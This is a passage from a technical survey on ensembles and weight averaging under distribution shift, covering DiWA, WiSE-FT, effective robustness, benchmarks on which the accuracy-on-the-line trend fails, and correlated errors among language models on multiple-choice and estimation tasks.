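| Robust satisficing ensemble | 36.3 | 72.0 |

A rule that always predicted the hardest class would score 100% on this test. The improvement may therefore come partly from giving more weight to models that often predict this class, rather than from telling the classes apart better. Averaged over all strengths of shift, the method scored 40.3% on the film reviews and 74.1% on the questions, compared with 39.9% and 71.3% for the best single model.

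The results on natural shifts are similar. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the method classified 72.1% of the comments correctly and the best single model 71.6%. The other five ways of optimising the weights also combined eight models, but they scored between 68.8% and 70.6%, below the best single model. On news headlines from later years, the method scored 78.8% and the best single model 78.2%.

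### Which networks can share averaged weights

Averaging the weights of unrelated networks usually fails, even if they make the same predictions. One reason is that the hidden units of a network have no fixed order. Consider a network with two hidden units that computes

a₁ max(0, w₁x) + a₂ max(0, w₂x)

With w = (1, −1) and a = (1, −1), the output is always x. Swapping the two units gives w = (−1, 1) and a = (−1, 1), and the output is still x. But if we average the weights of these two networks, every weight is zero and so is every output.

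Vieira and colleagues trained ensembles of graph networks from different starting weights. The members of each ensemble made very similar predictions, but a network with their average weights generally did worse than a single member. On the classification tasks, even the best averaged network was less accurate than the worst individual one. On the regression tasks, its predictions were about as poor as always guessing the same value.

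Averaging the weights of networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained network usually works, since the error tends to stay low along the line between their weights. Presumably each hidden unit keeps roughly the role it had in the pretrained network, so averaging combines units with similar roles. This makes model merging possible, where the weights of several trained models are combined into one model. A model soup is a merged network made by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned networks.

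### DiWA on DomainBed

DiWA, the method proposed in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, works as follows:

1. Take a network pretrained on ImageNet and add a new final layer for the task. This layer can have random weights, or one can first train it alone while the rest of the network stays fixed.
2. Fine-tune many copies from this shared starting point. Each run has its own learning rate and other settings, drawn from narrow ranges, and its own order of examples and random changes to the images.
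3. From each run, keep the weights that had the highest accuracy on validation data from the training sources.
4. Average the weights of all the runs. Alternatively, rank the runs by validation accuracy and go down the list, adding each one only if it does not lower the validation accuracy of the averaged network.

The paper tested DiWA on the five natural-image datasets of DomainBed, a benchmark that divides each dataset into several sources, or domains. One domain serves as the test and the others as training data, and each domain takes its turn as the test. One of the datasets, TerraIncognita, comes from Beery and colleagues' camera traps. The accuracies below are in per cent, and the last column is for networks whose final layer was trained first:

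| Method | All five, random final layer | All five, final layer trained first | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 64.6 | 65.6 | 50.4 |
| Weights averaged along one run | 66.6 | 67.1 | 51.4 |
| Predictions of 20 networks averaged | 67.1 | 67.2 | 50.8 |
| DiWA, selected from 20 runs | 67.0 | 67.5 | 51.6 |
| DiWA, all 20 runs | 66.8 | 67.6 | 51.4 |
| DiWA, 60 runs | 67.1 | 68.0 | 51.9 |

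With 20 runs, averaging weights did about as well as averaging predictions. It scored 0.4 points higher when the final layer was trained first and 0.3 points lower when that layer started out random. Averaging the weights from different points in a single run gained 1.5 points over one network, compared with 2.0 for DiWA, although the experimenters still chose that run from 20.

On camera-trap images from new sites, combining 60 runs raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, to 51.9%. This gain is uncertain because the single network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.8 points across three divisions of the data.

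Averaging only selected runs helped when some runs were bad. With a randomly initialized final layer, it gave 50.5% accuracy on TerraIncognita, compared with 48.9% for averaging all 20 runs.

Varying the training objective added further diversity. On the artistic pictures of everyday objects, one network scored 62.9%, and averaging the weights of 20 ordinary runs gave 67.3%. The score rose to 68.4% when the 20 runs included some trained with Mixup and some with CORAL. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels, and CORAL encourages a network to represent images from different domains in similar ways.

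### Averaging a pretrained network with its fine-tuned version

Lin and colleagues used WiSE-FT, a method that averages CLIP's weights with those of its fine-tuned version. The method needs only one fine-tuning run. Before that run, CLIP can already classify images by comparing them with short descriptions of each class.

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raises its accuracy on ImageNet but lowers it on most shifted versions of the dataset. It also makes the network overconfident. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs hard for ordinary networks, the fine-tuned CLIP was right 37% of the time, with an average confidence above 70%. The fine-tuned network can therefore dominate an average with the original CLIP. Temperature scaling adjusts a network's outputs, so it doesn't directly fix this problem in WiSE-FT, which combines the weights.

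Lin and colleagues' method, BANG, prevents the overconfidence during fine-tuning. It uses Mixup and label smoothing, which trains towards a probability of, for example, 0.8 for the correct class instead of 1. The table gives accuracies in per cent on ImageNet and five shifted versions of it:

| Network | ImageNet | V2 | Renditions (R) | A | Sketch | ObjectNet | Mean of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
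| Pretrained CLIP | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.6 | 49.8 | 48.2 | 53.0 | 58.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 | 70.9 | 65.6 | 36.7 | 46.3 | 49.6 | 53.8 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Fine-tuned with Mixup and smoothing | 82.9 | 72.7 | 65.8 | 43.6 | 48.5 | 52.2 | 56.6 |
| BANG | 81.6 | 73.1 | 79.7 | 58.2 | 54.8 | 58.9 | 64.9 |

WiSE-FT beat both of the models it averages on all six datasets. Its lead over the better one was only 0.4 points on ImageNet, but on the shifted versions it ranged from 1.1 points on renditions to 5.7 on sketches. This OOD gain is larger than DiWA's on DomainBed, but the models WiSE-FT averages also differ more. CLIP learned from a wide range of captioned images, and fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered its score on renditions by 12 points. Some of WiSE-FT's gain therefore comes from restoring abilities the pretrained network already had. Some of the shifted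 images may also resemble CLIP's original training data, in which case they are OOD only relative to the fine-tuning data.

BANG added 1.9 points to the mean. Better calibration may not be the only reason, because Mixup and label smoothing also raised the fine-tuned network's own mean from 53.8% to 56.6%. To test this, Lin and colleagues divided the ordinary fine-tuned network's weights by various constants before averaging, which reduces its influence without retraining. This nearly matched BANG, so most of the improvement probably comes from balancing the two networks.

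### Running costs

The methods differ greatly in what they cost to train and run. Here are rough costs relative to one network, leaving out pretraining. The first three rows use the measurements of Zamyatin and colleagues, and the others follow from how the methods work:

| Method | Training | Stored parameters | Runs per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, four members | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, four runs | 1.2 | 1 | 4 |
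| BatchEnsemble, four members | 4.1 | 1.004 | 4, in one batch |
| Calibrated ensemble, two models | about 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DiWA, 20 runs | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| WiSE-FT | 1 | 1 | 1 |

BatchEnsemble saved memory but little training time, because all four members trained on every example. DiWA uses all 20 of its training runs, which takes less extra computation than it seems if a developer would have done those runs anyway to find good settings. Developers usually keep only the best run from such a search.

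The robust satisficing ensemble takes a lot of computation to run, since every input goes through eight language models, the largest with 24 billion parameters. Choosing the weights takes little by comparison. On a dataset of news headlines, it took Cetinkaya and colleagues 1.44 seconds once they had the models' predictions.

### The types of shift and the choice of settings

Most of these benchmarks contain the kinds of shift that favour averaging. The corruption tests add blur and noise, which change how an image looks but not what it shows, and they don't make a spurious feature point to the wrong class. According to *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ye and colleagues found that diversity shift dominates in all five natural-image datasets of DomainBed. The main exception is the three anticorrelated shifts that Kumar and colleagues tested, on which the ensemble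 did worse than its robust member. A good average score on DomainBed therefore tells us little about how an averaged model would perform at a hospital where a shortcut from the training data had reversed.

How researchers choose settings also affects how far the scores apply elsewhere. DiWA's developers selected runs with validation data from the training domains, and Kumar and colleagues chose temperatures with only ID data, which is the right procedure when no labels from the new source are available. But OOD results can still influence choices indirectly. The robust models in the calibrated ensembles came from earlier papers that had already reported good results under shift, and a developer facing a new shift might not know which robust method to pick.

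Other methods have a setting whose best value depends on the shift. WiSE-FT can mix its two networks in unequal proportions, but Kumar and colleagues warn that finding a good proportion may require OOD data. On the film reviews, raising the robust satisficing ensemble's target loss τ improved accuracy under severe shift, up to a τ of about 0.9, but reduced accuracy when there was no shift. A developer who doesn't know how severe the shift will be therefore can't tell whether raising τ will help.

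Small differences between methods on DomainBed also warrant some caution. An earlier paper reported an average of 63.3% for a single network. DiWA's developers got 64.6% in their own runs, and 65.6% when they trained the final layer first. Together, these changes raised the baseline by 2.3 points, about as much as DiWA gained by averaging. The six DiWA averages in the table range from 66.8% to 68.0%, and quoting only the highest means using the test results to choose it.

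## Ensembles compared with single models of equal accuracy

In most of the benchmark tests, averaging several networks raised accuracy on both in-distribution and shifted data, as a better single network usually would. Researchers have therefore compared ensembles with single models of equal in-distribution accuracy to find out whether averaging gives any extra protection against distribution shift.

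### Accuracy on the line and effective robustness

The standard for this comparison comes from two surveys, Taori and colleagues' *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) and Miller and colleagues' *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). Both measured the ID and OOD accuracy of many trained networks and found that ID accuracy often predicts OOD accuracy very closely. On a graph of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, the networks lie near a straight line, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line.

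The axes usually show Φ⁻¹(accuracy) rather than accuracy itself, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a gain of one point removes a large share of the remaining errors or successes. Suppose that the line for some pair of datasets is

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) − 0.6

The line then predicts an OOD accuracy of about 75% for a network with 90% ID accuracy, 81% for one with 93%, and 85% for one with 95%.

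Effective robustness is the OOD accuracy a model has above this prediction. A network that scores 90% ID and 81% OOD has an effective robustness of about six points. An ensemble that scores 93% ID and the same 81% OOD has none. If the ensemble's members each score 90% ID and 75% OOD, averaging has improved accuracy on both kinds of data, but the OOD gain is no larger than expected from the ID gain. According to Abe and colleagues, the two surveys found very few networks or training methods with any effective robustness.

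### Ensembles on the line for single networks

Abe and colleagues tested whether ensembles are an exception. They reused 137 networks with 32 architectures that Miller and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10, and 78 ImageNet networks, each with a different architecture, that Taori and colleagues had collected. These single networks determine the line.

The ensembles were built from ten architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Each architecture was trained five times, changing only the random seed. Each ensemble averaged the probabilities of four of the five copies, which gives five possible ensembles per architecture. There were three kinds of new data: fresh test sets collected by the original datasets' procedures (CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2), a dataset with the same classes as CIFAR-10 but images from ImageNet (CINIC-10), and artificially corrupted images.

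The ensembles fell on the same line as the single networks, so an ensemble's OOD accuracy was almost exactly what one would expect of a single network with the same ID accuracy. When Abe and colleagues fitted separate lines to the two groups, every line had a correlation above 0.84, and the coefficients differed by at most 1%.

The same was true of cross-entropy loss and the Brier score. For calibration, they had to use a squared version of the usual calibration error, because the usual version measured on ID data is a poor predictor of its value on OOD data. With the squared version, ensembles were no better calibrated on OOD data than single networks that were equally well calibrated on ID data. This is compatible with Ovadia and colleagues' finding that ensembles stay better calibrated under distortion, since that study did not control for ID performance.

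Ensembles whose members could differ in architecture and training method also had no effective robustness. Abe and colleagues built them by sorting the 137 and 78 networks into groups of similar ID accuracy and averaging the predictions of four randomly chosen networks from each group. Three methods that imitate an ensemble within one network, including Monte Carlo dropout and BatchEnsemble, had no effective robustness either.

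The members of all these ensembles are on or near the line, but WiSE-FT averages CLIP with its fine-tuned version, and CLIP was already unusually accurate on shifted data for its ImageNet accuracy. In Lin and colleagues' tests, WiSE-FT was about as accurate as the fine-tuned network on ImageNet but about nine points more accurate on the shifted datasets. It probably got its effective robustness from CLIP. This is consistent with Abe and colleagues' finding that averaging did not create effective robustness when the members had none.

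### One larger network in place of four smaller ones

An ensemble and a single network could have the same overall accuracy and still do well on different images. To check this, Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network, WideResNet-18-4. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. For every image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on the score of a single ResNet-18.

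The ensemble and the wide network improved on largely the same images. The correlation between their gains was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Comparing an ensemble of VGG-11 networks with the same wide network gave a similar result on CINIC-10.

Part of this correlation is automatic, because both gains are measured against the same ResNet-18. When that network classifies an image badly, both alternatives are more likely to improve on it. If the scores of all three models were independent and equally variable, the correlation between the two gains would be 0.5. Abe and colleagues therefore ran control comparisons that have the same automatic correlation. The gains of the ensemble and the wide network were about as similar as those of two equally good ensembles, or two equally good single networks. This result is better evidence than the correlation alone that averaging and widening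 do much the same thing.

Consistent with the earlier sections, Abe and colleagues confirm that ensembles beat their members on both familiar and shifted data, and they call averaging a reliable way to improve a network. They also note that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward. A developer who already has four trained networks can average them immediately, while finding a better architecture may take many more training runs. They conclude that the choice between an ensemble and a single network should depend on such practical matters, since they found no benefit under shift that only an ensemble can provide.

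### Disagreement and uncertainty on new data

Developers also use ensembles to detect unfamiliar inputs, because their members tend to disagree more on shifted data, as the retrained ResNet-50 networks did on ObjectNet. Abe and colleagues asked whether this disagreement adds information beyond the members' own probabilities.

They measured a prediction's uncertainty as U = 1 − Σp², where the sum runs over the classes. This is 0 when one class has all the probability, and largest when all classes are equally probable. For an ensemble that averages probabilities,

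uncertainty of the ensemble = average uncertainty of the members + variance of their predictions

Suppose two members give "cow" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, with "camel" as the only other class. Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The ensemble gives "cow" 0.7, so its uncertainty is 0.42. The 0.08 difference is the variance, the same quantity that lowers the ensemble's Brier score.

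Abe and colleagues tested whether ensemble members disagree more about new images than about familiar ones when they are equally unsure of both, as they would if disagreement were a separate sign of shift. They used ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each made up of five networks. Among images with the same average uncertainty, the variance was nearly the same on ID and OOD data. The differences were at most a few percentage points or were not statistically significant.

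The members therefore disagree more on new data because new data contain more images that each member is unsure about. An alarm based on disagreement would detect little shift that one based on the members' average uncertainty would miss. This is a limitation of these ensembles rather than of averaging in general. In a toy example with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty can be calculated exactly, Abe and colleagues found that the variance was much higher away from the training data even after the same adjustment.

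### Very wide models as infinite ensembles

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, offer a theoretical reason for these results. They study random feature models, which resemble a neural network in which only the last layer learns. Such a model predicts

h(x) = (1/√D) Σ θᵢ φ(ωᵢ, x)

where the sum runs over D features. The numbers ωᵢ are random and stay fixed, and training chooses the weights θᵢ. The model is overparameterised if it has more features than there are training examples. Many choices of weights then fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squares.

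Their main theorem states that averaging infinitely many of these models, each with its own random features but the same training data, gives the same prediction for every input as training a single model with infinitely many features. This makes sense because averaging removes the variance that comes from the random features, and an infinitely wide model has no such variance, so both are left with the bias, the error that every such model tends to make.

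The theorem covers regression with squared error and little or no penalty on large weights. Dern and colleagues assume that the features rarely take extreme values and that the models can always fit the training data exactly. Most earlier work made the much stronger assumption that the features are normally distributed.

They are too weak to guarantee exact equality, however. Suppose there is one training input, with correct output 1, and each model has two features. Each feature is equally likely to be type A, which is 1 at both the training input and a new input, or type B, which is 2 at the training input and 0 at the new one. At the new input, a model with two A features predicts 1, a model with one of each predicts 0.2, and a model with two B features predicts 0. The average over all models is 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35, while the infinitely wide model predicts 0.2. With 100 features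 per model, the average is 0.202. The equality is exact for normally distributed features with mean zero, but in general it is safer to treat it as an approximation that improves as the members get wider.

The approximation seems to be good in practice. In a simulation with six training examples, Dern and colleagues saw no difference between the average of 10,000 models and one infinitely wide model. When they trained neural networks to predict Californian house prices, large ensembles of small networks differed substantially from a single large network, but the difference shrank once the ensemble members had more capacity than the data required. This change was more gradual than in random feature models, whose features, unlike a neural network's, do not adapt to the data.

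A finite ensemble and a single random feature model with the same total number of parameters also make similar predictions with high probability. Abe and colleagues did not compare models of equal size. Dern and colleagues describe the wide network in that comparison as four times as wide as a ResNet-18. The number of weights in most layers is proportional to the product of their input and output widths, so the wide network would have about 16 times as many weights as one ResNet-18, while the ensemble would have only four times as many. The ensemble may therefore have reached the same accuracy with fewer parameters. In Hidayat's experiments at Delft, by contrast, one larger network beat two smaller ones with nearly the same total number of parameters.

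### Why forcing members to disagree can do harm

Dern and colleagues cite several papers, including later work by Abe and colleagues, in which methods for making ensemble members less alike harmed ensembles of large networks. Bagging is one such method, although it nearly always helps ensembles of small models such as decision trees.

One possible reason is that errors cancel less easily in ensembles of large networks. Small models often make sizeable errors in different directions, so pushing them apart can help the errors cancel. A large network already gives the correct class a probability near 1 on most familiar inputs, so it has almost no room to compensate if a diversity penalty lowers another member's probability. For example, if two members both give the correct class 0.98, the ensemble's Brier score is 0.0008. If the penalty moves one of them to 0.60, the average falls to 0.79 and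 the ensemble's score worsens to 0.088.

Disagreement among an ensemble's members can still be useful where the training data don't determine the answer, so DivDis and D-BAT encourage it only on inputs from a new source.

### How label noise can reverse the line

The finding that ensembles have no effective robustness depends on a line fitted to the ID and OOD accuracies of single networks. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identifies conditions under which this line slopes downwards, meaning that networks with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy.

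They first trained small networks on a version of Coloured MNIST until the networks fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. They then tested the networks on images with correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. When few training labels were wrong, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rose together. When many were wrong, out-of-distribution accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose.

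A larger experiment used satellite images in which the region of the world predicted the label. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned more than 400 networks, varying the architecture, width and training settings, and added label noise with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, ID and OOD accuracy were negatively related. Without the noise, the relation was positive, so the spurious link to the region was not enough by itself to make it negative. The relation was also positive, though weaker, among networks that had not fitted all the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early.

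They explain this by nuisance features, properties of the input unrelated to the label. A network cannot fit a wrong label using the relevant features, so it memorises the example by putting small weights on many nuisance features. These weights may do little harm on familiar data, but if a new source shifts many nuisance features at once in a direction that opposes the weights, the effects add up.

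For example, suppose a linear classifier puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 nuisance features and gives an input a score of 2, where a positive score means the correct class. In the new data, each feature changes independently, by −0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 1. The score then changes by −5 on average, also with a standard deviation of 1, so the classifier is almost certainly wrong. With only ten such features, the average change is −0.5, and the classifier is almost certainly still right.

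Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear classifiers. In their simulations, a larger dataset raised ID accuracy but also contained more wrong labels to memorise, so the classifier used more nuisance features and its OOD accuracy fell. These results show that an upward line on one pair of datasets may not hold for another. They don't show that the line is reversed in Abe and colleagues' data, where single networks clearly followed an upward line.

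### Benchmarks in which shortcuts keep working

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) criticize the benchmarks more directly in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that a benchmark can test whether models rely on spurious features only if it includes a shift that makes those features harmful. Relying on them then raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy, so the models should not follow an upward line. An upward line is therefore a sign that the benchmark lacks such a shift.

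Coloured MNIST shows how large the shift has to be for the line between ID and OOD accuracy to slope downwards. In its pooled training data, the shape rule is right 75% of the time and the colour rule 85%. If colour were still right 80% of the time in the test, the colour rule would beat the shape rule on both datasets, so models that relied more on colour would have higher ID and OOD accuracy and would lie on an upward line. The line slopes downwards only if colour is right less than 75% of the time in the test, and the actual figure is 10%. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper, similarly states that the spurious relation must reverse or become sufficiently weak.

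The researchers then examined widely used datasets and found that most show accuracy on the line. The datasets came from DomainBed and a similar collection, WILDS, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). The paper's 2026 conference version, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, recommends looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that change spurious relations.

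Whether a benchmark is misspecified depends on what it is for. Someone who wants to know how a model will do at the next hospital needs test data like that hospital's. If shortcuts usually keep working there, an upward line is accurate and useful. But the same data cannot show how the model would do if a shortcut stopped working. Most of the shifts Abe and colleagues used, such as newly collected versions of the original test sets, were not designed to make a spurious feature point to the wrong class.

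### Subsets on which better models do worse

Accuracy on a new dataset can rise with ID accuracy overall but fall on some of the examples. Suppose that, as ID accuracy improves across a set of models, accuracy rises from 70% to 90% on four-fifths of the new data and falls from 60% to 40% on the remaining fifth. Overall accuracy still rises from 68% to 80%, which hides the fall.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such subsets. It works as follows:

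1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the training source and record each one's ID accuracy.
2. Record which OOD examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Give each OOD example a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples as negative as possible. A penalty keeps the total weight close to the desired size of the subset.
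4. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the selection.

The last step matters because a search through thousands of examples could find a negative correlation by chance. The researchers used 60% of the models to select the examples, 20% to choose settings and 20% for the final test. For each dataset, the table shows the largest listed subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less.

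| New data | Correlation, all examples | Size of subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, photographs from a new collection | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
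| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camera traps, new site | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Randomly chosen subsets nearly always kept a clearly positive correlation. The examples that most models got wrong often had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect does not simply pick difficult examples. The chest X-ray result was weaker but still held when selection and testing used models with different kinds of architecture.

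The evidence is stronger for some datasets than for others. Salaudeen and colleagues say that using rank correlations doesn't change their conclusions, but the rank correlation is positive on the largest subsets for hospital 5 and the PACS sketches. The negative values for these two datasets seem to depend on a minority of the models. For the chest X-rays, a graph in the paper shows −0.60 for the same subset instead of −0.46, but both values are negative.

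The size of a subset is also a poor guide to how much harm is done. If accuracy falls from 60% to 40% on 1,000 images as ID accuracy improves, and every model scores 90% on 9,000 others, accuracy on all 10,000 falls only from 87% to 85%. Its correlation with ID accuracy can still be close to −1. OODSelect can therefore enlarge a subset with examples on which all models do about equally well, so the 77% figure does not mean that better models did worse on 77% of the X-rays.

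Wrong labels could also explain some of the pattern. A better model is more likely to predict the true class of a mislabelled image, and so be marked wrong. Mislabelling alone could hardly explain the largest subsets, but a few mislabelled examples could contribute to a negative correlation when the other examples are neutral.

Some signs suggest that the subsets are meaningful. X-rays with certain abnormalities of the lining of the lungs made up 68% of the subset and 61% of the full dataset. The share of images showing medical devices also differed, which is relevant because a classifier can use a chest tube as a shortcut. The selected camera-trap images include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the others include bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. These differences fit an explanation based on spurious features but do not establish it, since nobody edited the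 images to test which features mattered.

In an early version of their abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that the upward line is "often" an artefact of combining unlike examples. The published version uses the more cautious "can be", which fits the evidence better.

### Ensembles where the line fails

These criticisms limit how far Abe and colleagues' result on effective robustness extends. It holds for the shifts they tested and concerns average performance over each dataset. An ensemble and a single network with the same average could still differ on a subset where a spurious feature misleads most networks. If accuracy on that subset fell as ID accuracy rose, an ensemble that followed the same trend would have higher ID accuracy than its members but lower accuracy on the subset.

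Other parts of the result do not depend on the line, including Abe and colleagues' finding about disagreement. They also compared the ResNet-18 ensemble with the wider network image by image, and neither had a distinct set of images on which it improved. Dern and colleagues' theorem applies to each input separately, so where its approximation is good, an ensemble and a very wide model must also perform alike on any subset of inputs.

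Lin and colleagues' experiment with 32 colour patches suggests that ensembles can sometimes do better than their ID accuracy predicts. In one test, averaging 16 networks raised accuracy on the shifted images by 15 points. Better ID accuracy can hardly explain the gain, because the patches predicted every training label and even single networks presumably had near 100% ID accuracy. However, the experiment did not include a larger single network, and one wide enough to use all the patches might have done as well.

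The next test is to measure ensembles on the subsets that OODSelect found, since Salaudeen and colleagues list only single networks among their models. The nearest published test seems to be *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022), which groups images by how strongly they confuse a model. It distinguishes features that suggest one wrong class, as a background of sea suggests a ship, from features that weakly suggest several classes. Averaging helped on images with the second kind of feature. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' account, in which errors cancel when spread over different wrong classes, but the paper did not choose its groups by whether the line fails on them.

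Four of the seven datasets in the table have only two classes, so errors on them cannot cancel in this way. An ensemble therefore seems unlikely to do much better than its members on the X-ray, tissue and comment subsets, unless its members rely on different features. It has a better chance on the camera-trap images, which have ten classes. Salaudeen and colleagues have published the subsets, so anyone could check both predictions by training several networks on the same data and averaging their outputs.

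## Errors shared by separately built models

Members of a deep ensemble usually have the same training data and architecture, so their errors often coincide. Even language models from different companies share many of their errors. Combining these models usually gives better results than the average member, but seldom better than the best one.

### How often two wrong models agree

On a multiple-choice question, a language model acts as a classifier whose classes are the options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models, most of them from two public leaderboards. On HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options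 would have matched a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% by chance.

These chance rates assume that all the wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. Suppose one of three wrong options receives 70% of the errors and the others receive 20% and 10%. Two models that shared only this tendency would agree on 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of their joint errors. The 60% is therefore weak evidence that the models reason alike. Voting works less well in either case, because wrong answers are harder to outvote when they fall on the same option.

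Models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, agreed more often when both were wrong. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these similarities. According to their regression for HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on 60% of their joint errors, and two that are each one standard deviation more accurate agree on about 74%.

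Nobody has established why more accurate models share more errors. Kim and colleagues point to research suggesting that different models come to represent text internally in similar ways. Faulty answer keys may also contribute, since two accurate models that both give the true answer will both be marked wrong when the key is wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Raw agreement is misleading because two accurate models agree whenever both are right. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

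CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is the same quantity for two independent models that are as accurate as the real ones and spread their errors evenly across the wrong options. If every question has four options and the models give the correct one average probabilities of a and b, chance agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/3.

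Suppose two models agree on 80% of such questions. If each is right half the time, chance agreement is 33% and CAPA is 0.70. If each is right 80% of the time, chance agreement is 65% and CAPA is 0.42. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity, measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so question difficulty probably does not explain the trend.

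*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed the same 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning. The share of models that chose the most common wrong answer varied by question from about 23%, the level expected by chance, to 100%.

### A vote on Colombian law

Shared errors also limited a majority vote in a more recent test. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from 12 developers. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, and the average model about 75%. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% right, which beat 11 of the models but not the top four.

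Manrique and colleagues attribute this to correlated errors. When models were wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Unequal accuracy also matters, because two models with scores of about 58% counted as much in the vote as the best one. But shared errors seem to be the larger cause. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time, even though each model would be much weaker than Gemini.

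At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' claim that the models collectively know the answers, because with four options, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of the questions.

The models' answers also clustered by accuracy rather than by developer. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. This comparison used raw agreement, so it partly reflects the questions that both models got right.

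A few of the hardest questions concerned a court ruling issued after the models were trained or a document missing from the prompt. The benchmark mixes these with ordinary questions, so its results do not isolate the effect of a distribution shift.

### Averaging numerical estimates

Numerical estimates, though not classifications, allow a direct measurement of how much error remains after averaging. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models 529 questions whose answers can only be estimated. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1.

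Every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, pulling its answers towards about a million. Each model also overestimated on average. If these average biases had been independent, combining the 15 models would have shrunk the bias by a factor of 3.87, the square root of 15. Because the biases all had the same sign, the combined bias was exactly as large as the average model's.

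The models also made similar errors on individual questions. The errors in two answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.91 if the answers came from one model and 0.59 if they came from different models. By the variance formula, 30 answers from one model are worth 1.1 independent answers, and 30 from different models would be worth about 1.7.

Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. Combining five different models of similar accuracy gave 6.6% less error, on average, than combining five copies of one of them, but did no better than combining five copies of the best one. None of the 4,928 mixtures Fortuna and Bertalanič tried clearly beat a combination of copies of the most accurate model.

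When five copies of a model saw each other's answers and revised their own, the spread of their answers fell by 93%, but the error they shared hardly changed. Someone who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have become much more confident without good reason.

The models had at most 72 billion parameters and did not use extended reasoning, so larger systems may behave differently. The study also did not compare familiar questions with shifted ones.

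### Combinations that beat their best member

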